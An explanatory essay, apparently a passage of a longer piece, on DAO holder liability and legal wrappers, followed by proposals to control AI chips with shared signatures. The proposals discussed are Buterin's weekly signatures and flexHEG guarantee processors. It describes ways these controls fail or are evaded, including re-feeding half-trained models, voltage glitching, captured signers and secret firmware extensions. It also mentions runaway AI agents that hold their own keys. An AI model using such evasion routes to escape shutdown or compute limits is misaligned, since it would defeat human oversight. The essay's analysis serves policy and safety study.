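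In the 2024 ruling *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, a federal court found that Lido was a general partnership under California law if the plaintiff's claims were true. People can form a general partnership by running a business for profit together, even if they never sign anything, and each partner can be liable for all of its debts. According to Patton Sullivan Brodehl LLP's *The “DAO Jungle” Chronicles*, another federal court reached a similar conclusion in 2023 about bZx DAO, which was later renamed Ooki.

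According to Dynamis LLP's *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, Samuels claimed that Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly had taken an active part in managing Lido, but did not claim this about the fourth investor, Robot Ventures. The court dismissed the claim against Robot Ventures and let the case against the other three continue, without deciding whether they were liable.

Coinspeaker reported that Miles Jennings, general counsel of Andreessen Horowitz's crypto business, called the ruling a big setback for decentralized governance. His employer was a defendant, but his concern is reasonable.

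### Why cautious holders might not vote

A tiny risk of liability can outweigh a small holder's reason to vote. In the earlier example of vote buying, opposing an attack was worth about 25 cents to a person with $5,000 in tokens. A one-in-a-million chance of having to pay Ooki's whole penalty would cost that person an expected 64 cents.

An attacker who plans to steal the treasury under a false name has less to fear from a lawsuit than an investment fund with a public address. If liability keeps the fund from voting, taking over the DAO becomes cheaper. CFTC commissioner Summer Mersinger dissented in the Ooki case partly because she thought basing liability on voting would discourage good governance. It is hard to tell how much liability reduces turnout, which is already low for other reasons.

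Abstaining may not protect holders either. If Orrick is right that nonvoters also belong to the DAO, the only safe choice is to sell. The Lido ruling is more reassuring for small holders, because the claim against an investor with no alleged role in management failed.

Removing all liability would let any company hand its keys to a crowd, keep the business going and leave its victims with nobody to sue, as Ooki's founders tried to do. A better rule would make people liable in proportion to their actual control, so that a fund that helps run the DAO would be liable for more than someone with a hundred tokens.

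When a DAO runs an AI system, the law should also protect people who vote to stop the system. Under the CFTC's theory, any vote that affects the outcome makes a holder a member, including a vote to shut down a harmful agent. Holders who recognize the danger would have a legal reason not to vote.

### Giving a DAO a legal form

A legal wrapper is a company, foundation or association that a DAO adopts so that the law doesn't treat it as a general partnership. Wyoming has let DAOs register as limited liability companies since 2021. In 2024 it added the decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association, or DUNA, for groups of at least 100 members. A DUNA can run a business but can't distribute the profits to its members as dividends.

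Members of a DUNA are not liable for its debts just because they belong to it or vote. The DUNA itself can own property, sign contracts and be sued. It can also appoint an agent to receive legal papers, so a regulator doesn't need to serve them through a chat box.

Uniswap's token holders voted to adopt a DUNA in September 2025, and NounsDAO has also adopted one. Other DAOs use foundations abroad. ENS, which runs a naming system for Ethereum, has one in the Cayman Islands.

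Legal wrappers protect voters partly at the expense of victims. If a DAO's AI system causes $5 million of harm and the treasury holds $1 million, the victims may not be able to recover the other $4 million from its members. Lawmakers could require DAOs that run risky systems to carry insurance in return for limited liability.

A wrapper doesn't make a system easier to stop, either. The wrapper's agent can receive a court order within hours, but the system keeps running until people with the right keys act on it. A DAO could fix this by giving a named administrator the power to pause the system, so that a court could order that person to use it. This wouldn't work for an AI agent that holds its own keys and has no owner, unless its developer had built in a pause.

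## Proposals for AI chips that need several signatures

Even an AI agent with no owner needs computers to run on. Two proposals would control the chips in those computers with shared keys, so that running a large AI system would require several signers to approve, whoever owned it. Nobody appears to have built a complete version of either proposal.

### Buterin's weekly signatures

In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Vitalik Buterin responds to critics who feared that superintelligent AI might be only about six years away, too soon for better defenses alone to keep people safe. His first answer is to make people legally liable for harm that AI causes. If he became convinced that the world needed something stronger, he would want a way to cut its available computing power by about 90–99% for one or two years, to give people time to prepare. It might work like this:

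1. Manufacturers add a trusted chip to industrial-scale AI hardware, but not to consumer devices.
2. Once a week, three major international bodies each issue a signature. At least one of the three has no military ties.
3. The hardware keeps running only if it receives all three signatures.

The same signatures would work for every device, so the signers couldn't switch off one country's machines and leave another's running. Buterin prefers this design to a legal ban because governments tend to exempt their own armed forces from safety laws, and he thinks militaries are the most likely cause of a disaster with superintelligent AI. He also expects the weekly check to be annoying enough that people would resist extending it to laptops.

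Buterin argues that a year of working in "wartime mode" could be worth a hundred years of complacent work. He also thinks that cutting computing power by a factor of 10 to 100 could decide whether people or a runaway AI win a fast-moving conflict. Both claims are his judgments rather than calculated results. He concedes that the plan has holes and is only a stopgap, because what takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

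The design would work much better for a general slowdown than for a problem with one system. To stop a single dangerous model, the signers would also have to shut down the same kind of chips in every hospital and bank that relied on them. A refusal to sign would take up to a week to have an effect, which is too long to interrupt an attack like the 35-minute theft from Bittensor's users.

### What happens when nobody signs

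Buterin's chips stop by default. A designer could instead let chips run by default and require signatures to stop them. For three signers, the main options are:

| Rule | If nobody signs | Who can stop the chips | Who can keep them running |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three must sign to continue | They stop | Any one signer | All three together |
| Two of three must sign to continue | They stop | Any two | Any two |
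| Two of three must sign to stop | They keep running | Any two | Any two |
| All three must sign to stop | They keep running | All three together | Any one signer |

The two middle rules give the signers equal power as long as everyone responds. They differ only when people are absent, deadlocked or unable to communicate, which is likely in the kind of crisis these keys are for.

Stopping by default is safer if AI is the main danger, but it makes accidental shutdowns common. If three signers must all sign every week, and each is on time with 99% probability, all three signatures arrive on time in 97% of weeks. The chance of an interruption within a year is then about 79%, assuming missed deadlines are independent. For that chance to fall to 1%, each signer could miss only about one deadline in 300 years.

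Requiring two of the three signatures would cut the yearly risk to about 1.5%, but one worried signer could no longer stop the chips. Signers could instead keep signing every week but make each signature last four weeks. A signer would then have to miss four weeks in a row to cause a shutdown, but a deliberate refusal could also take four weeks to stop the chips.

The signing bodies might also program a computer to sign every week, to avoid an accidental shutdown. In practice, the chips would then run by default again until someone turned the program off. To prevent this, the rules could require named people to approve each signature, although after a few uneventful years those people might approve signatures without much thought.

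### A processor and a casing for each chip

The second proposal is more selective. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes security hardware, called flexHEG, that could block a particular kind of computation and allow the rest. David Dalrymple came up with the original concept and outlined it with co-authors in an interim report, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2024).

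A flexHEG device has two main parts, a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure. The processor sits between the AI chip and the rest of the world, where it can read the data and instructions going in and out. The enclosure surrounds the processor and the chip. If someone tries to open it, sensors trigger a mechanism that wipes the device's secret keys. The mechanism could also blow microscopic fuses on the AI chip, permanently disabling it.

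The owner of the chip can use the processor just to prove things, for example that a model took less than a certain amount of computing to train, without revealing how it was trained. Or the processor can enforce rules. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, sketch how many devices could together enforce a limit on the size of a training run:

1. Each processor counts the calculations its own chip performs.
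2. When the chip sends data to another chip, the processor attaches a log of how many calculations each chip has contributed so far.
3. The receiving processor adds any new chips to its own log. If a chip is already there, it keeps the higher count, so that no work counts twice.
4. When the total reaches the limit, the processors block further training.

A developer could try to get around the limit by saving a half-trained model and feeding it back in as if it were new data. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne propose holding back unexplained data for a few months. With a limit of 10²⁶ calculations and a three-month delay, a model that needs ten times as many calculations would take about two and a half years to train.

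A rule like this could halt the development of larger models while hospitals and banks kept using existing ones. It wouldn't help if an existing model turned out to be dangerous, unless it also covered how people use models.

### Changing the rules

The guarantee processor accepts new firmware, the low-level code that contains the rules, only with enough signatures. In Petrie and Aarne's pseudocode, the processor hashes the new firmware and checks each signature against a list of authorized signers, ignoring duplicates and signatures from anyone not on the list. It accepts the update once it has counted k valid signatures.

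An update can also change k or the list of signers. Any k signers could therefore expel the rest, as in a Safe wallet, unless such changes required more than k signatures. The firmware would be open source, so signers could inspect it and check its hash before signing, to avoid being deceived as Bybit's executives were.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest a basic arrangement for a treaty. The signers would be major states or groups of states, and all of them would have to approve each new version of the chips' rules. Owners might refuse to install stricter rules, so each version would expire after perhaps three months, and a chip without an update would then lock down. If the signers couldn't agree on new rules, a majority could extend the old ones.

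With five signers, a single refusal would block a new rule, but three would have to refuse an extension before the chips stopped, so no state could threaten on its own to shut down everyone's computers. Because any state could block a new rule, the one most willing to take risks would decide how strict the rules can become, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge. The other four could threaten to let the chips lock down, but carrying out the threat would shut down their own computers too.

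A majority could also cheat by publicly approving stricter rules and secretly extending the old ones for use in its own data centers. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each signer's key inside a guarantee processor that numbers every signature and won't produce two that conflict. They leave the details to further research.

Another option is to let any one signer stop AI research, on the grounds that research could affect all of humanity and should have every major party's consent. Chips that only run finished models could fall back on a permanent set of basic rules that still allowed ordinary use. This would make stopping by default much less disruptive, and I think it is the most promising way to combine the two proposals. But the chips would have to distinguish research from ordinary use reliably, and if the basic rules had a security flaw, nobody could fix it without the owners' cooperation.

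### What remains to be built

Petrie and Aarne mention an existing prototype that measures a chip's power use, which can help identify what kind of work the chip is doing. They estimate that a major outside effort costing $10–100 million could produce a working version for leading AI chips. The effort would develop a casing that reveals tampering, a modified network card to act as the guarantee processor, and software that checks rules automatically. They wanted the hardware ready by 2027, in time for a wave of new data centers.

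Most of the components have precedents. Banks and governments have long used tamper-resistant casings for the chips that protect their keys, but a casing for AI chips has to let out far more heat. In the 2025 talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple cited a US military research project from 2013 to 2017 as evidence that software without exploitable bugs is possible. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple call for a publicly funded program to develop the technology openly.

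Writing the rules may be harder than building the hardware. A model that searches software for security flaws performs the same calculations whether its user wants to fix the flaws or exploit them. Petrie and colleagues accept that no chip can detect this difference. Dalrymple had hoped for chips that would enforce the rules entirely on their own, so that no authority would need to know who owned them or where they were. The four co-authors concluded that early versions would need physical inspections, and therefore a register of owners and locations.

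### Captured signers and pressure from states

Under Buterin's plan, someone would have to control all three signers to keep AI running despite a warning, but only one to shut it down. A government could pressure any signer with offices or staff in its territory, and if it could pressure all three, they would no longer be independent. Buterin doesn't name the signers or explain who would choose them. The online essay *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* lists who would issue licenses and enforce the rules as unsolved problems for hardware controls.

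States might also use control over chips against political opponents or foreign rivals. Aarne and Petrie would limit enforcement to specialized AI chips, require several states to approve each rule, and always allow small-scale computing. They add that governments would impose some kind of control anyway if they came to see AI as no less dangerous than nuclear weapons, and that flexHEG could make that control less intrusive.

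That is a fair point, but a system built for safety could still be used for other purposes. Any group with enough signatures could add rules unrelated to safety, and Aarne and Petrie admit that firmware that prevents this would be hard to write. Devices that only verify claims would be less open to abuse because they wouldn't give governments any new way to stop a computer.

It would be more dangerous if one state found a way to disable the mechanism on its own chips. It could then veto every new rule and be the only state not bound by the old ones. If it could also block extensions, it could shut down everyone else's chips. Buterin's plan is especially vulnerable to this, because any state that controlled one of the three signers could shut down the others' chips by withholding that signature. If a majority could extend the old rules, as in the basic arrangement, the other states' chips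 would keep running, but those states would still be bound by rules that the cheating state could ignore.

Aarne and Petrie think this risk alone could make enforced rules unacceptable to major states. They expect an agreement based only on verification to be more stable, because a state that caught another cheating could immediately stop complying too. In their simple model of two rival powers, both would join and stay in an agreement if they saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe without one. The model assumes breaking the agreement first gives at most a 75% chance of winning the race, and that winning is worth about one and a half times as much as the existing balance of power. A government that valued victory much more might still cheat.

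### Tampering and older chips

An attacker who can disable the signature check doesn't need any keys, so requiring thirty signatures instead of three wouldn't prevent the attack. In one known method, voltage glitching, the attacker briefly disturbs a device's power supply at the moment it checks a signature, which can make the device accept a false one.

To guard against tampering, Petrie and Aarne propose seals, cameras, casings that disable the chip, and protection against glitching. When they wrote, only four devices on the market had the top rating in the US standard for tamper resistance. Nobody had publicly broken one of the four, but someone had broken an older IBM device. It is unclear whether any of these devices would withstand an attack by a well-funded state. But a state would have to modify a great many chips to train a leading model, and inspectors or spies might notice. Two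 rival blocs could also each supply a guarantee processor for the same device, which would lock down if the processors disagreed.

Chips that people already own are a more immediate problem. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add the hardware to their designs. Older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become too weak for the most advanced AI development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Adding parts to existing machines would be quicker but less secure. In the meantime, a treaty would need a register of unprotected chips.

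This delay also limits what Buterin's plan could achieve. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year and every new chip had the mechanism, older chips would still provide more than 10% of the total for over three years and more than 1% for over six and a half. By the time a 99% cut became possible, a laptop could do work that needed a supercomputer at the start, since Buterin estimates that this shift takes five years.

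### A target for attackers

A system that can stop most of the world's AI hardware would attract criminals and hostile governments. Destroying one of Buterin's three keys, or keeping its owner from using it, would stop all the hardware that the system controls. Backup copies would protect against this but give thieves more places to look. Stealing a key wouldn't be enough to stop the hardware, because the thief could add a signature but couldn't prevent the owner from signing. An attacker could also try to block delivery of the signatures, although Petrie and Aarne note that similar licenses could reach the machines by any channel, even without an internet connection.

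Petrie and colleagues would keep the self-destruct mechanism entirely separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely. This protects the chips from permanent damage, but a malicious update could still stop them from working. Issuing one would require k signatures, and the harm would spread only as fast as owners installed it. A staged rollout would give the signers time to notice the problem and withdraw the update.

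### Tracking chips in the United States

Lawmakers have so far focused on locating chips rather than sharing control over them. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to keep advanced AI chips from reaching China. The bill also called for annual studies of other security mechanisms that the government could later require, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Cotton Introduces Bill to Safeguard Advanced AI Chips*. A House committee passed a version in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

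In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to include the act in the annual defense bill, which had not yet become law. The act would require exported chips to have location tracking or inventory monitoring, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The same week, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its own tracking software.

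A trusted computer can check a chip's location by measuring how quickly the chip answers a message. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometers away. This helps officials find a smuggled chip but doesn't stop it from running. Petrie and colleagues also describe a chip that locks down if it can't confirm its location. They see export controls as a possible route to flexHEG, because the same security hardware could later enforce an international agreement. Until then, one government and the manufacturers would control the hardware, without the shared keys that are supposed to prevent abuse.

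A former congressman objects even to the tracking requirement. His opinion column, Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), quotes an industry group's warning that such mechanisms are "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". He compares the bill with the strict US satellite export rules of 1998, which encouraged foreign companies to build satellites without American parts. Nvidia's decision to require its own tracking software weakens the claim that tracking can't work, but the satellite comparison is harder to dismiss.

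The same concern is stronger for chips that need several signatures, since few buyers would want hardware that foreign bodies could switch off. According to the column, Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. If such chips lacked the mechanism, a refusal to sign would stop only the machines of countries that had joined the agreement. Aarne and Petrie would therefore want every country that can make AI chips to take part, with international monitoring of the factories.
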